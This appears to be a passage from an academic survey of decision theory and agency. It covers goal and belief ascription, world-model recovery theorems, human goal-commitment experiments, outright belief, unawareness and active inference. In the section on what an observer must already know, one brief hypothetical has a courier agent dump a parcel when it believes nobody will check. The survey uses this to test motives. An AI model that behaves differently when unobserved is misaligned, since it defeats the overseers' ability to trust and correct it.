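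McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for goals and beliefs together. An observer imagines an environment that a system might believe it is in, where success may occur at any step. The observer may ascribe that belief, and the goal of succeeding at least once, if the system's behaviour maximises the probability of doing so. Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. If the system behaves deterministically, there is an environment in which no other behaviour would do as well. For instance, the twitching robot might believe that a single wrong twitch would rule out success forever. Random behaviour can't be uniquely best, because a robot that does as well as possible by tossing a coin would do just as well by always acting as if the coin had landed heads.

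McGregor and colleagues admit that such beliefs will rarely help to explain a real agent. Their framework also shows how a sensible goal can make an agent's behaviour misleading about its beliefs. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a courier has to get a contract to a client at least once. In the morning it leaves a copy at her office, where it is 90 per cent sure that she is working. If she is there, she now has the contract and will stay all afternoon; otherwise, she is at home. In the afternoon the courier should take a spare copy to her home, because only there could another copy make a difference. An observer who assumed that the courier was looking for the client would infer that it expects to find her at home, although it gives this a probability of only 10 per cent.

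The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to stop expected utility theory from becoming empty. In his example, a traveller named Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, which looks like a cycle. Maurice explains that staying at home would be cowardly when he could go mountaineering, so for him it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could go to Rome. But if every such difference counted, nobody's preferences would form a cycle. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This condition might allow for Maurice's worry about cowardice, but it presumably rules out the direction of a robot's thousandth twitch.

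Broome's condition solves the problem, but it changes the theory by making some preferences irrational because of what they are about. It is also hard to apply to machines, since people have no settled view of what a robot could reasonably care about.

### Ascriptions that help to predict

Another reply to the charge of emptiness is that ascribing a goal has content when it helps someone predict what will happen. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, imagine a scientist who has no concept of a mind. She studies a small blob at the bottom of a slope. In each trial a ball rolls down and falls from one of two chutes within five seconds, and in over 90 per cent of trials the blob ends up directly under that chute. The blob never exceeds a certain speed. If she knows which chute the ball will fall from, she can predict roughly where the blob will be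 after three seconds without knowing how it works, because it must be close enough to reach that chute in time.

The scientist reasons backwards from an outcome, much as people do when they predict what someone with a goal will do. She can predict better if she also knows what can affect the blob. Suppose a trapdoor sometimes sends the ball to the other chute, and the trapdoor's position can't affect the blob in time. She should expect the blob to go where the ball would have fallen if the trapdoor had stayed shut. In McGregor and Chrisley's account, an imagined situation like this one, where the trapdoor stays shut, plays the role of a belief. The scientist has good reason to use it even though she has never heard of beliefs.

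In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a way to calculate how probable such explanations are. They describe a "device" by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They then use Bayes's rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. They illustrated the method with objects moving around a small simulated grid. McGregor and colleagues regard their own theorem as a challenge to this approach, because any deterministic behaviour is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs. The result must therefore depend on which goals the observer considered likely beforehand.

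In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure that makes this dependence explicit. The analyst names a goal, or a set of possible goals, and calculates how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect agents, the analyst takes each achievable average level of success and finds the most random policy that achieves it. The score comes from the policy that best predicts the agent's choices.

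Suppose a sign tells the courier each morning which of two routes is ten minutes faster, and each route is faster half the time. The courier takes the faster route on 90 mornings out of 100, and makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. If the analyst supposes that it wants short trips, the best prediction gives the faster route a probability of 0.9 every morning. Random guessing gives it 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the average improvement is

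0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

A courier that always took the faster route would score 1, and one that chose by tossing a coin would score 0. If the analyst instead assumes that our courier wants to use the bridge as often as possible, its score is 0, because it uses the bridge on exactly half the mornings.

So the measure can favour one goal over another. But a courier that took the slower route every morning would also score 1 for the goal of short trips, because the levels of success include the lowest possible one. A high score shows that journey times matter to the courier's choices, but not whether it wants them short or long. And if the analyst could choose one exact series of twitches as the goal, the twitching robot would also get a perfect score.

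### Recovering a causal model from choices

If an observer knows what an agent is trying to achieve, the agent's choices can reveal a lot about what it has learnt. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps choosing well after an experimenter changes its surroundings and tells it what she changed, without letting it practise. The thermostat wired to a cooler would fail this kind of test, but a good doctor should pass it when she moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the facts its success depends on.

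Suppose the courier minimises expected minutes and can see neither the river nor the bridge before it sets out. The experimenter wants to find r, the probability that the bridge is open when the river is high.

1. She raises the river and tells the courier. It takes the ring road, so r must be below 2/3.
2. She now leaves part of the experiment to chance. She always raises the river, but with probability 1 − q she also opens the bridge herself. She tells the courier the value of q but not what happened.
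3. She repeats this with different values of q. The courier takes the bridge when q is low and switches to the ring road at 5/9.
4. At that point the two routes must be equally good. The bridge saves 10 minutes if she has opened it, and otherwise costs an extra 20 − 30r minutes on average. So q(20 − 30r) = 10(1 − q), which gives r = 0.4.

If a similar experiment with a low river gives 0.9, the courier's choices imply that the river affects the bridge. This can't be just a correlation, because the experimenter set the river's level herself. Richens and Everitt prove that further experiments of this kind can recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's utility, along with the probabilities. This works for almost all decision problems of this kind, except finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable affects how much an outcome varies but not its average.

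If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones, the recovered probabilities will be slightly wrong and some weak causal links may be missing. In practice the experimenter would also see only a limited number of choices, whereas the theorem assumes she can get as many exact answers as she likes. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments the experimenter would need.

### Agents that can meet many goals

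Most agents affect the facts their success depends on. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) cover such agents by varying the goals and keeping the environment fixed. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and receives goals with up to n steps. For each goal, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve. This condition concerns only the agent's competence, so its preferences needn't satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms or Savage's.

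The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose the courier has a 70 per cent chance of getting straight through a certain level crossing each time it drives up. An observer tells it to drive up ten times and get straight through either at most r times or more than r times. It must first flash its left light if it is aiming for "at most r" or its right light if it is aiming for "more than r". The courier can't influence the barrier, so it should aim for whichever result is more likely. The chance of getting through at most six times is 35 per cent, and the chance of getting through at most seven times is 62 per cent. A perfect courier therefore switches from the right light to the left when r goes from 6 to 7, and the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.7.

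With longer goals, the observer can estimate the probability more precisely. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.7, goals of 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.07. If δ is 0.5, which means the agent may succeed only half as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is still wrong by at most about 0.09. So even an agent that often fails must have learnt a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough.

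By contrast, an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

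A model recovered in this way is less complete than Richens and Everitt's causal network. If the river and the bridge always change together, a courier can meet every goal without knowing which of them affects the other. The courier needs to know this only if somebody might interfere with one of them.

It is also debatable whether such a model amounts to a set of beliefs. The theorem shows that the environment's probabilities can be reconstructed from the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses them to plan. A courier with an enormous lookup table would also meet the condition if the table had a good entry for every goal. But the result is still more informative than Savage's theorem about what an agent has learnt. As Richens and colleagues point out, one may be able to fit a utility function and probabilities to an agent that acts completely at random, although it needn't have learnt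 anything.

The theorem is not much help with false beliefs, such as those of a drone whose map mislabels a highway, because a competent agent's model has to be roughly true. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the agent only has to do nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers that model, whether or not it is true. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which someone who holds the choice-pattern view would question.

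### What the observer must already know

These theorems don't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they give the observer more information to begin with.

| The observer knows | The observer can recover | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy and its environment | Its goal, apart from the choice of scale | The agent is perfectly rational, and the observer sees it in enough different environments |
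| The agent's policy and the goals it is meeting | A model of its environment | The agent does nearly as well as possible at many goals, or after many known changes |
| The agent's policy and its environment, but not how rational it is | Neither its goal nor its biases | None |

An observer can test how competent an agent is without first modelling its environment. If the courier achieves a goal 60 per cent of the time, its δ for that goal is at most 0.4, because no courier can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. The observer also doesn't need to know why the courier follows instructions. It may want parcels to reach their owners, or it may want the dispatcher to keep sending it jobs. As long as it succeeds often enough, its lights reveal the same probability for the level crossing.

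So it is easier to find out from behaviour what the courier has learnt about the roads than what it ultimately wants. To distinguish the two motives, the company could give it a job where they lead to different choices, such as a delivery the dispatcher will never hear about. If the courier leaves the parcel in a ditch, it probably didn't care about the parcel's owner. But if it delivers the parcel, the company learns something about its motives only by assuming the courier believed nobody would check.

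## Whether people who have set a goal still act as utility maximisers

Psychologists who infer people's goals from their movements often assume that people act roughly like an agent that solves a Markov decision process (MDP) optimally. Such an agent chooses each step by considering all the rewards it could still collect, regardless of which one it was heading for a moment ago. If Bratman is right that people tend not to reconsider their intentions, they should sometimes keep a goal that this agent would drop. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three computer games.

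### Two restaurants on a grid

In the first game, players used the arrow keys to move a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. The researchers asked them to take as few steps as possible and promised a small bonus for efficiency, but didn't mention intentions. They also ran an MDP on the same maps, adding some random error so that it would make mistakes as people do. Changing the amount of error can't make an MDP favour one of two equally good paths.

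Fifty students played ten rounds each, knowing that every step carried a 10 per cent chance of a random push into a neighbouring cell. In the last round, however, the push was planned. When a player first moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program put the figure one cell over on the other restaurant's side. The restaurants had been equally far away until then, so the player's original choice was now two steps further than the other one. Still, 35 of the 50 players (70 per cent) went to their original choice, while none of 50 runs of the MDP did. The effect size was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1.

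Some of the random pushes in earlier rounds had left the two restaurants equally close. Players stuck with their original choice in 30 of these 41 cases, while the MDP did so in 26 of 52. Players also persevered more when they had taken longer to show where they were going. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to longer deliberation, though a player who turns late is also closer to the restaurant.

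Another game added barriers that formed crossroads, where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept both within reach. The paths were equally long, so the MDP favoured neither. The 20 human players, however, chose the path to a single restaurant about 86 per cent of the time when they had taken four steps before reaching the crossroads, 65 per cent after two steps, and 43 per cent when the crossroads came at the start. The researchers compare this to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

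They repeated the experiment online with 61 people. Those who faced the same kind of crossroads took the path to a single restaurant 64 per cent of the time after four steps, but 34 per cent of the time at the start. So people seemed to keep their options open on purpose before they had had time to choose. For the other participants, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both paths kept both restaurants within reach. This group showed no reliable preference for either path, so the layout of the barriers is unlikely to explain the result.

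In the last game, 20 people ate dots on a grid that always contained two. Whenever a player ate one, the other stayed and a new one appeared. A player who had already decided where to go next should favour the old dot. When both were equally near, the odds of choosing the old dot were 1.34 to 1, and players set off towards it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new one. The MDP again had no preference. The players were still flexible, choosing the old dot in only 17 per cent of rounds when it was five steps further away than the new one, but they chose the new dot in just 4 per cent of rounds when it was further away by the same distance.

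The first game is the best evidence against the MDP, because most players did worse by the standard they had been given. But they lost only two key presses, so the result doesn't show that people would give up much to keep a goal. The dots are weaker evidence of commitment, since the old dot had been on the screen for longer and players didn't have to look for it.

### Children and onlookers

A follow-up with children helps with this last problem. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave the dot game to 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds. When both dots were equally near, the six-year-olds chose the old one 58 per cent of the time, much like the adults at 60 per cent, but the five-year-olds chose it only 42 per cent of the time. The five-year-olds too had seen the old dot for longer, so that alone isn't enough to make someone choose it. It is less certain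 that five-year-olds prefer new dots. Across all distances they chose the old dot 44 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval of 37 to 51 per cent.

The same children did a task that measures how much someone prepares for an event instead of reacting when it arrives. Children who prepared more tended to stick with the old dot more (a correlation of 0.40). Both tendencies develop at around this age, so the correlation doesn't establish that one depends on the other.

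Other people's presence matters too. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the restaurant game in four settings, with 50 people in each (*Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, 2025).

| Setting | Kept to the original restaurant after the final push | Average extra steps in the first nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone in a room | 56% | 0.51 |
| Sharing the grid with an AI agent they believed was a person | 88% | 1.67 |
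| Sharing the grid with another person | 92% | 1.00 |
| Playing alone while someone in the room read a book | 86% | 0.53 |

The players who shared a grid knew that the other player's choice did not affect them. They still went to a different restaurant from the AI agent in 70 per cent of rounds, and mostly gave way when the agent had shown its destination first. This probably explains their extra steps.

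The condition with the person reading a book is more informative. Distraction is unlikely to explain the reader's effect, because the players navigated as well as those who were alone until the final push. The researchers suggest that people regard sticking to a goal as a virtue and do it more in public. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. In the 2023 study, 70 per cent of solitary players kept to their original restaurant, and a rise from that figure to 86 per cent would be only borderline significant.

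### Why stubbornness might pay

These results contradict a model in which people care only about restaurants and steps. A rational choice theorist can reply that people also have other advantages and disadvantages to consider. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give the best version of this reply in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025). (Holton here is the psychologist Eleanor Holton, not the philosopher Richard Holton.) They argue that a habit that loses people points in a laboratory may still serve them well over a lifetime, and give three reasons.

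Bratman points out that plans save a limited agent effort. Someone who has decided to make lasagne would have to work out new steps to switch to a curry, and a housemate may already be on the way home with the pasta. People can also save effort by choosing goals with little thought and planning carefully only afterwards. In a 2015 experiment by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris, people tended to select a goal by habit, based on what had been rewarding before, but planned flexibly how to reach it.

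Commitment also protects people from temptation, as with the smoker who resolved to refuse a cigarette at Friday's party. Someone intent on lasagne may not even notice a takeaway shop on the way home. In one study that Holton and colleagues review, people who had just been reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a word for a temptation, such as "basketball".

The last reason concerns motivation. People may play football to stay healthy and see their friends, but they need the aim of scoring to decide where to kick the ball. Similarly, a child can work hard on a tower of blocks and knock it down as soon as it is finished. An adopted goal seems to produce its own rewards, which keep people going when the real benefits are distant or abstract.

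The review also considers a familiar but incomplete explanation, that people persist because they don't want to waste what they have already invested. In a 2022 experiment, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked adults and children to choose between two goals, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Some learnt how demanding each goal would be before choosing and others only afterwards. Those who found out afterwards tended to keep their goal even when it was the more demanding one, although they had not yet invested anything in it.

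### Filling a fishing net

The most detailed evidence behind the review comes from *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024). Thirty people tried to fill as many fishing nets as they could in a limited number of turns. On each turn they saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer. Only a full net earned a reward. Each net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost its contents. The offers drifted from turn to turn and sometimes rose or fell sharply.

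The researchers compared the players with a nearly optimal model, which simulates many possible future offers and picks the kind of seafood that should fill the net soonest. This model described people's choices better than several simpler ones. But people were more reluctant to switch than the model predicted, and the difference grew as the net filled. The model accounts for how full the net is, so a sensible wish to finish a nearly full net doesn't fully explain this reluctance.

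In a separate session, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed up between turns, and the players had to say where each had appeared. They were faster and more accurate at locating the kind they were collecting, even though they knew this task did not affect the offers. Players whose attention favoured the current goal more were also more reluctant to give it up (correlation 0.50, confidence interval 0.17 to 0.73).

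A player might have reason to switch because the current offer has become much worse or another has improved. As the net filled up, both kinds of change affected players' choices less, but the effect of better alternatives faded faster. So players close to finishing still noticed when their own goal was going badly but increasingly overlooked the alternatives.

The researchers also tested 26 patients with brain lesions. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, were less committed to their goals and did better at the game as a result. So commitment reduced people's rewards in this game. If commitment was worthwhile, its benefit must have been something that didn't count towards the score, such as saved effort.

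### Is the effort of thinking enough?

Cheng and colleagues accept that limited thinking power could explain much of what they found. A player who has already planned a route to one restaurant does less work by sticking to it. Taking the path to a single restaurant also leaves only one destination to think about.

They doubt that saving effort is the full explanation, however. Some of their maps were empty grids, on which planning a new route takes hardly any effort. At a crossroads, a player who wanted to save effort could pick a path at random instead of working out which one keeps both restaurants within reach. It is also odd that people avoided commitment at the start if it saves effort. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, add that people who reached the crossroads later had had more time to think, yet were more biased.

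The empty grids are not a decisive objection, because Holton and colleagues can say that people bring to an easy game a habit that suits harder problems. This defends the habit, but a player who walks two extra steps on an empty grid still doesn't maximise utility on that occasion, even if we count the effort of thinking. Holton and colleagues also point out that switching costs don't explain why people are often flexible about means and rigid about ends. If the shop has no lasagne sheets, someone may drive across town for them and never consider making a different meal.

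### Adding the cost of switching

Suppose we simply add a cost to the utility function. Let d be the number of steps to the restaurant a player goes to, and let k be the cost of switching, measured in steps:

U = −d − k · (1 if the player switches, 0 otherwise)

If both restaurants were 6 steps away before the final push, the original one is now 7 steps away and the other 5. Staying with the original gives a utility of −7, and switching gives −5 − k. A player should therefore stay with the original if k is greater than 2.

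The same cost doesn't fit the dot game. In the equation Cheng and colleagues fitted to their data, the log odds of choosing the old dot are 0.47 + 0.56D, where D is the number of steps by which the old dot is nearer. The odds are even when D is about −0.84, so the preference for the old dot was worth less than one step. If switching costs more once someone has set off, which is plausible, then k must depend on how far the player has got with a goal.

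More importantly, the formula contains the word "switches", so it applies only if the model records which restaurant the player had chosen. The courier that chose its route the night before needed the same kind of record.

The 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues shows what such a model looks like in full. Their simulated player begins as an ordinary MDP that counts both restaurants equally. It observes its own moves and calculates, as an onlooker might, how probable it is that it is heading for each one. When the two probabilities differ by more than 0.08, it adopts one restaurant as its goal, usually the more probable one, and ignores the reward for the other. From then on it maximises

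r = r(goal) + 5.5 · r(clarity)

where r(clarity) is higher for moves that make its destination more obvious. This player avoided paths that kept both restaurants within reach, except near the start. After a push that left the restaurants equally near, it returned to its original choice in 90 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent of people. The researchers chose the numbers 0.08 and 5.5 to fit people's average choices at five distances from the crossroads, so the close match shows that such a mechanism could work, not that people have it.

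The simulated player maximises expected reward at every step, so in one sense it supports the rational choice model. But what it maximises changes when it adopts a goal. Someone who holds the choice-pattern view can accept this, because the player's earlier moves can count as part of its situation. On the mental-state view, the record of those moves has to be a mental state, much like an intention. Adding costs therefore keeps the mathematics of expected utility but gives up the claim that desires and beliefs about the restaurants are enough to explain the player's choices.

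A simpler possibility is that the record is only a route the player has already worked out and would rather not work out again. A fixed penalty for switching doesn't seem to fully explain behaviour in the fishing game, since it would make people respond equally to a better alternative and to an equally large setback. But if paying attention takes effort, a maximiser might also choose to ignore the alternatives.

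### An experiment to separate the two

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by independently varying whether players choose a goal and how much they have to think. Half the players would choose a restaurant and plan a route to it. The others would practise the same route as a memory exercise, knowing that they could later go to either restaurant. The experimenter would then make the other restaurant two steps nearer. Some players in each group would have to work out the new route themselves. The rest would see both routes and their lengths on the screen, type in the lengths to show that they had read them, and press one key to pick a route.

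| | Player must work out the new route | Screen shows both routes |
|---|---|---|
| Player chose the restaurant | Both explanations predict sticking | Only a separate state predicts sticking |
| Player only practised the route | Only the cost of thinking predicts sticking | Neither predicts sticking |

Chu and Schulz's experiment comes closest to the top right cell, because they designed it to need very little thought and people still kept their goals. This favours a separate state. But nobody in the experiment had prepared for a goal without choosing it, so it doesn't show how much preparation contributes on its own. To test that, an experimenter would have to check that players who practised a route hadn't also decided to use it.

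If players who chose a restaurant stuck to it even with both routes on the screen, a theorist could still fit their choices by adding a utility for finishing what one has started. This is close to the third reason in the review by Holton and colleagues, that an adopted goal produces rewards of its own. But the player would have this utility only because they had adopted the goal. If players instead switched as soon as thinking took little effort, and those who had only practised a route also stuck to it when thinking took a lot of effort, then commitment in these games would be little more than a way of reusing earlier work.

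## Whether forming beliefs is the same as assigning probabilities

People settle questions of fact as well as questions about what to do. Someone who has concluded that a shop is open normally stops wondering whether it is, much as a player who has chosen a restaurant stops comparing restaurants. If decision theory captures folk psychology, such beliefs are probabilities, and forming a belief means changing a probability in response to evidence.

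### One step of updating

The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization. As Staffel, in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, states it, an agent that learns q should give any claim p the credence it previously had in p on the assumption that q:

new Cr(p) = old Cr(p | q)

Bayes's rule provides a way to calculate the right-hand side. Suppose the courier robot has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge is open when it sees a queue of cars near the river. It expects a queue on 90 per cent of days when the bridge is closed and 20 per cent of days when it is open. Its new credence should be

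P(open | queue) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47

This is below 2/3, so the courier should now take the ring road.

A rational choice model can also calculate whether to gather more information. The ring road takes 30 minutes. Finding out whether the bridge is open would have a 0.47 probability of saving the courier 10 minutes, so the courier should be willing to spend up to 4.7 minutes finding out.

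But someone has to think of a question before calculating how useful the answer would be. The calculation also starts with a complete list of hypotheses, whereas people often form a belief by thinking of an explanation they hadn't considered before. Conditionalization also doesn't specify when to stop inquiring, so a courier whose credence that a bridge is open reaches 0.98 can still ask whether it is open.

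### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Staffel imagines someone choosing what to take to a vegan brunch. If she believes outright that the cookies contain no animal products, she takes this for granted and packs them. If she only has a high credence, she still has to consider what would happen if they contained butter.

The simplest way to define outright belief in terms of credence is to set a threshold, such as 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, anyone who knows the setup has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, so by this definition she believes that it will. The same goes for every other ticket. She also believes that one of the tickets will win, so her 1,001 beliefs can't all be true.

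Nothing is wrong with her credences. Her credence that the first k tickets will all lose is 1 − k/1000. Since belief requires a credence above 0.99, she believes that the first nine will all lose (0.991) but not that the first ten will (0.99). With a higher threshold, the same problem arises in a larger lottery, and a threshold of 1 would leave her with very few beliefs.

Henry Kyburg, who introduced the problem in 1961, kept the threshold and gave up the principle that someone who believes p and believes q should also believe "p and q". Giving up that principle is reasonable for large collections of beliefs. A courier with 200 addresses, each with an independent 99.5 per cent chance of being right, should probably rely on each of them, although the chance that all 200 are right is only 37 per cent.

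However, plans rely on beliefs in combination. Bratman tests a plan by whether the agent could carry out all of it if the agent's beliefs were true. This test makes little sense if those beliefs can't all be true together.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Richard Holton models belief on intention. In *Intention as a Model for Belief*, a 2012 talk at Ohio State University, he describes beliefs as stable, all-out states that make planning and coordination manageable for creatures with limited minds. He doubts that people have credences as philosophers usually understand them. Ordinary English lends this some support. People say they believe there is a one in six chance of rain, but not that they have a one-sixth belief in rain.

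Experiments also suggest that people ignore uncertainty when they reason. The psychologists Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy told one group that an animal in a story was probably a dog and another group that it was definitely a dog. Both groups thought it about equally likely to chew slippers, even though the first group remembered that it was only probably a dog. This doesn't show that people have no credences, because a person may remember a credence without using it. People also say things like "I think she'll come, but I'm not sure", which seems to express a degree of confidence.

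Staffel accepts that people have both outright beliefs and degrees of belief, and considers the popular view that outright beliefs simplify reasoning. Suppose you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is.

| Place | Credence that the match is there | Chance of rain there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

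The exact answer is 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772. If you take for granted that the match isn't in Los Angeles, you can average the other two chances and get 0.8, which is close enough for most purposes.

On this view, a person's outright beliefs can change with the situation. In Staffel's example, you tell a friend that your bus will get you to her house at six. If she replies that arriving any later would be very bad, you may start to consider that the bus could be late, although you have learnt nothing new about the bus. Similarly, a person can take for granted that her lottery ticket will lose when she plans her holiday, and stop doing so when someone offers to buy the ticket. She never has to rule out all 1,000 tickets in the same piece of reasoning, so this seems a better response to the lottery than Kyburg's.

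But when you simplify by ruling out Los Angeles, your credences in New York and Boston should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5, as if you had learnt that the match was elsewhere. Staffel argues that people can't make all such adjustments in realistic cases, because this would be as hard as conditionalizing, so they must use simpler methods that can leave their credences and beliefs incoherent. In response, *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* proposes a more manageable procedure that relies on outright beliefs about which claims influence which. For instance, if you believe that ticket prices don't influence the weather, you needn't reconsider one when you change your mind about the other.

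An agent also needs some way to decide which possibilities to ignore. Staffel points out that it can't calculate the expected utility of ignoring each one, because then it wouldn't save any effort.

Decision theory itself relies on ignoring possibilities. Wedgwood, in *Outright Belief*, argues that agents making decisions must treat some propositions as certain, even though these are less justified than elementary logical truths. The courier's calculation, for example, assumes that the bridge route takes exactly 20 minutes when the bridge is open. Wedgwood therefore gives agents both theoretical credences, which reflect their evidence, and simpler practical credences, which they use in decisions. On this account, an outright belief is a practical credence of 1.

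Others think we could do without outright belief. In 1970 Richard Jeffrey wrote that Frank Ramsey, who helped to found the theory of subjective probability, had "sucked the marrow out of the ordinary notion" of belief, and he asked to be shown what was left. An agent with unlimited computing power might need only credences, but a limited agent also needs a state that removes possibilities from its calculations. If we call this state a credence of 1 in a certain context, the agent's credences vary with context, and no single assignment of probabilities describes the agent.

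### A possibility nobody thought of

Suppose the courier discovers that the bridge is sometimes open only to light vehicles. On those days the courier would have to turn back, and the trip would take 70 minutes. The courier had never considered this possibility, so its old credences include no probability for it, and the courier cannot update them by conditioning on it.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, called reverse Bayesianism. An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the relative probabilities of the old ones. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as

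π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where π₀ and π₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any events it already knew about. If the courier started with 0.8 for "open" and 0.2 for "closed", the first should still be four times as probable as the second. But the rule doesn't determine the probability x of the new possibility. The expected time by the bridge is now 26(1 − x) + 70x minutes, so the courier should take the ring road if x is above about 9 per cent. Its choice depends on a number that neither reverse Bayesianism nor conditionalization provides.

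The old ratio may also change. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) points out that becoming more aware may change an agent's entire view, partly because the agent learns about its own unawareness. The courier might decide that its map is out of date and trust the map less about opening hours too. *Unforeseen Evidence* treats such changes as ordinary updating that accompanies the growth in awareness. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises a different problem, that somebody may mention a new possibility for strategic reasons. A rival firm that tells the courier about the weight limit may just want less traffic on the bridge.

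An agent can also expect to be surprised. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models agents who have beliefs about meeting objects they have never encountered. The courier could likewise reserve a probability of 0.05 for "something else", but the calculation also requires a trip time for that case, which would be hard to estimate.

Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds", in which an agent can list the relevant states and the consequences of each act. Someone who thinks of a new hypothesis is no longer reasoning within the small world they started with. Savage contrasted the proverb "look before you leap" with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it", and he thought no one could follow the first strictly, even when planning a picnic.

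### When exact updating costs too much

Exact updating takes a lot of computation even when the list of possibilities is complete. As Levine explains, it involves a sum over every possible state of the world. Forty roads that can each be open or closed have over a trillion possible states.

An agent can save effort by restricting itself to a simple family of beliefs. If the courier treats the roads as independent, it needs only one probability for each road, though it will then underestimate the chance that a flood closes several at once. After an observation x, it can adopt the belief q in this family with the lowest "variational free energy":

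F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ exact posterior) − log p(x)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far q is from the belief that Bayes's rule would give, and is zero only if they are the same. The term p(x) is the probability the agent gave the observation beforehand. An equivalent form of F avoids the computationally demanding sum, so the agent can minimise F without first working out the exact answer.

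Active inference, an approach from theoretical neuroscience, extends this idea from belief to action. It represents a goal as a probability distribution g over observations, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent would like to receive. The agent looks for a policy with a low expected free energy:

Σ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σ I(zₜ; xₜ)

Here xₜ is the observation at time t and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The mutual information I(zₜ; xₜ) is the amount the agent expects to learn about the state from the observation. Levine translates the goal into a utility for a whole course of events τ:

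u(τ) = Σ log g(xₜ)

Minimising only the first part of the free energy is then the same as maximising expected utility. Suppose the courier's goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to observing a parcel arrive on time, 0.09 to a late arrival and 0.01 to a lost parcel. Taking natural logarithms gives utilities of about −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. An even chance of a punctual parcel or a lost one has an expected utility of about −2.36, so the courier would slightly prefer this gamble to a guaranteed late arrival. The goal distribution therefore contains the same kinds of trade-off as a utility function. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) similarly compares choosing such a distribution to designing a reward function, and notes that both raise the question of where the preferences come from.

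Levine adds that any bounded utility on observations can take this form, up to a constant. However, for a goal such as turning the same way twice, the observations would have to include a record of the first turn. A goal about observations is also not quite a goal about the world, since a courier that cared only about seeing a receipt would be satisfied with a forged one.

The translation leaves out the information term. An expected utility maximiser values information only if it might lead to a better choice. A courier of this kind has no reason to check the bridge if its next delivery is on its own side of the river. Active inference still gives checking a value of log 2, or about 0.69, if the courier's credence that the bridge is open is 0.5. The courier would accept an observation half as probable under its goal distribution to gain that much information. Levine calls valuing information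 directly a less demanding substitute for planning. It also resembles ordinary curiosity more than the calculation about the queue does.

This term can change what an agent does even when the agent sees everything relevant. The expected free energy then equals the divergence between the observations the agent expects and its goal distribution. If the goal gives 70 per cent to coffee and 30 per cent to tea, the agent does best by choosing at random with those probabilities. An agent with the translated utility would drink coffee every day. *Active inference* (2019) makes the same point more generally: ensuring consistency with a distribution differs from maximising reward. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) brings the expected utility agent closer to active inference by limiting how much it can deliberate. The two kinds of agent are then identical in a Markov decision process, but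 their objectives still differ when part of the state is hidden.

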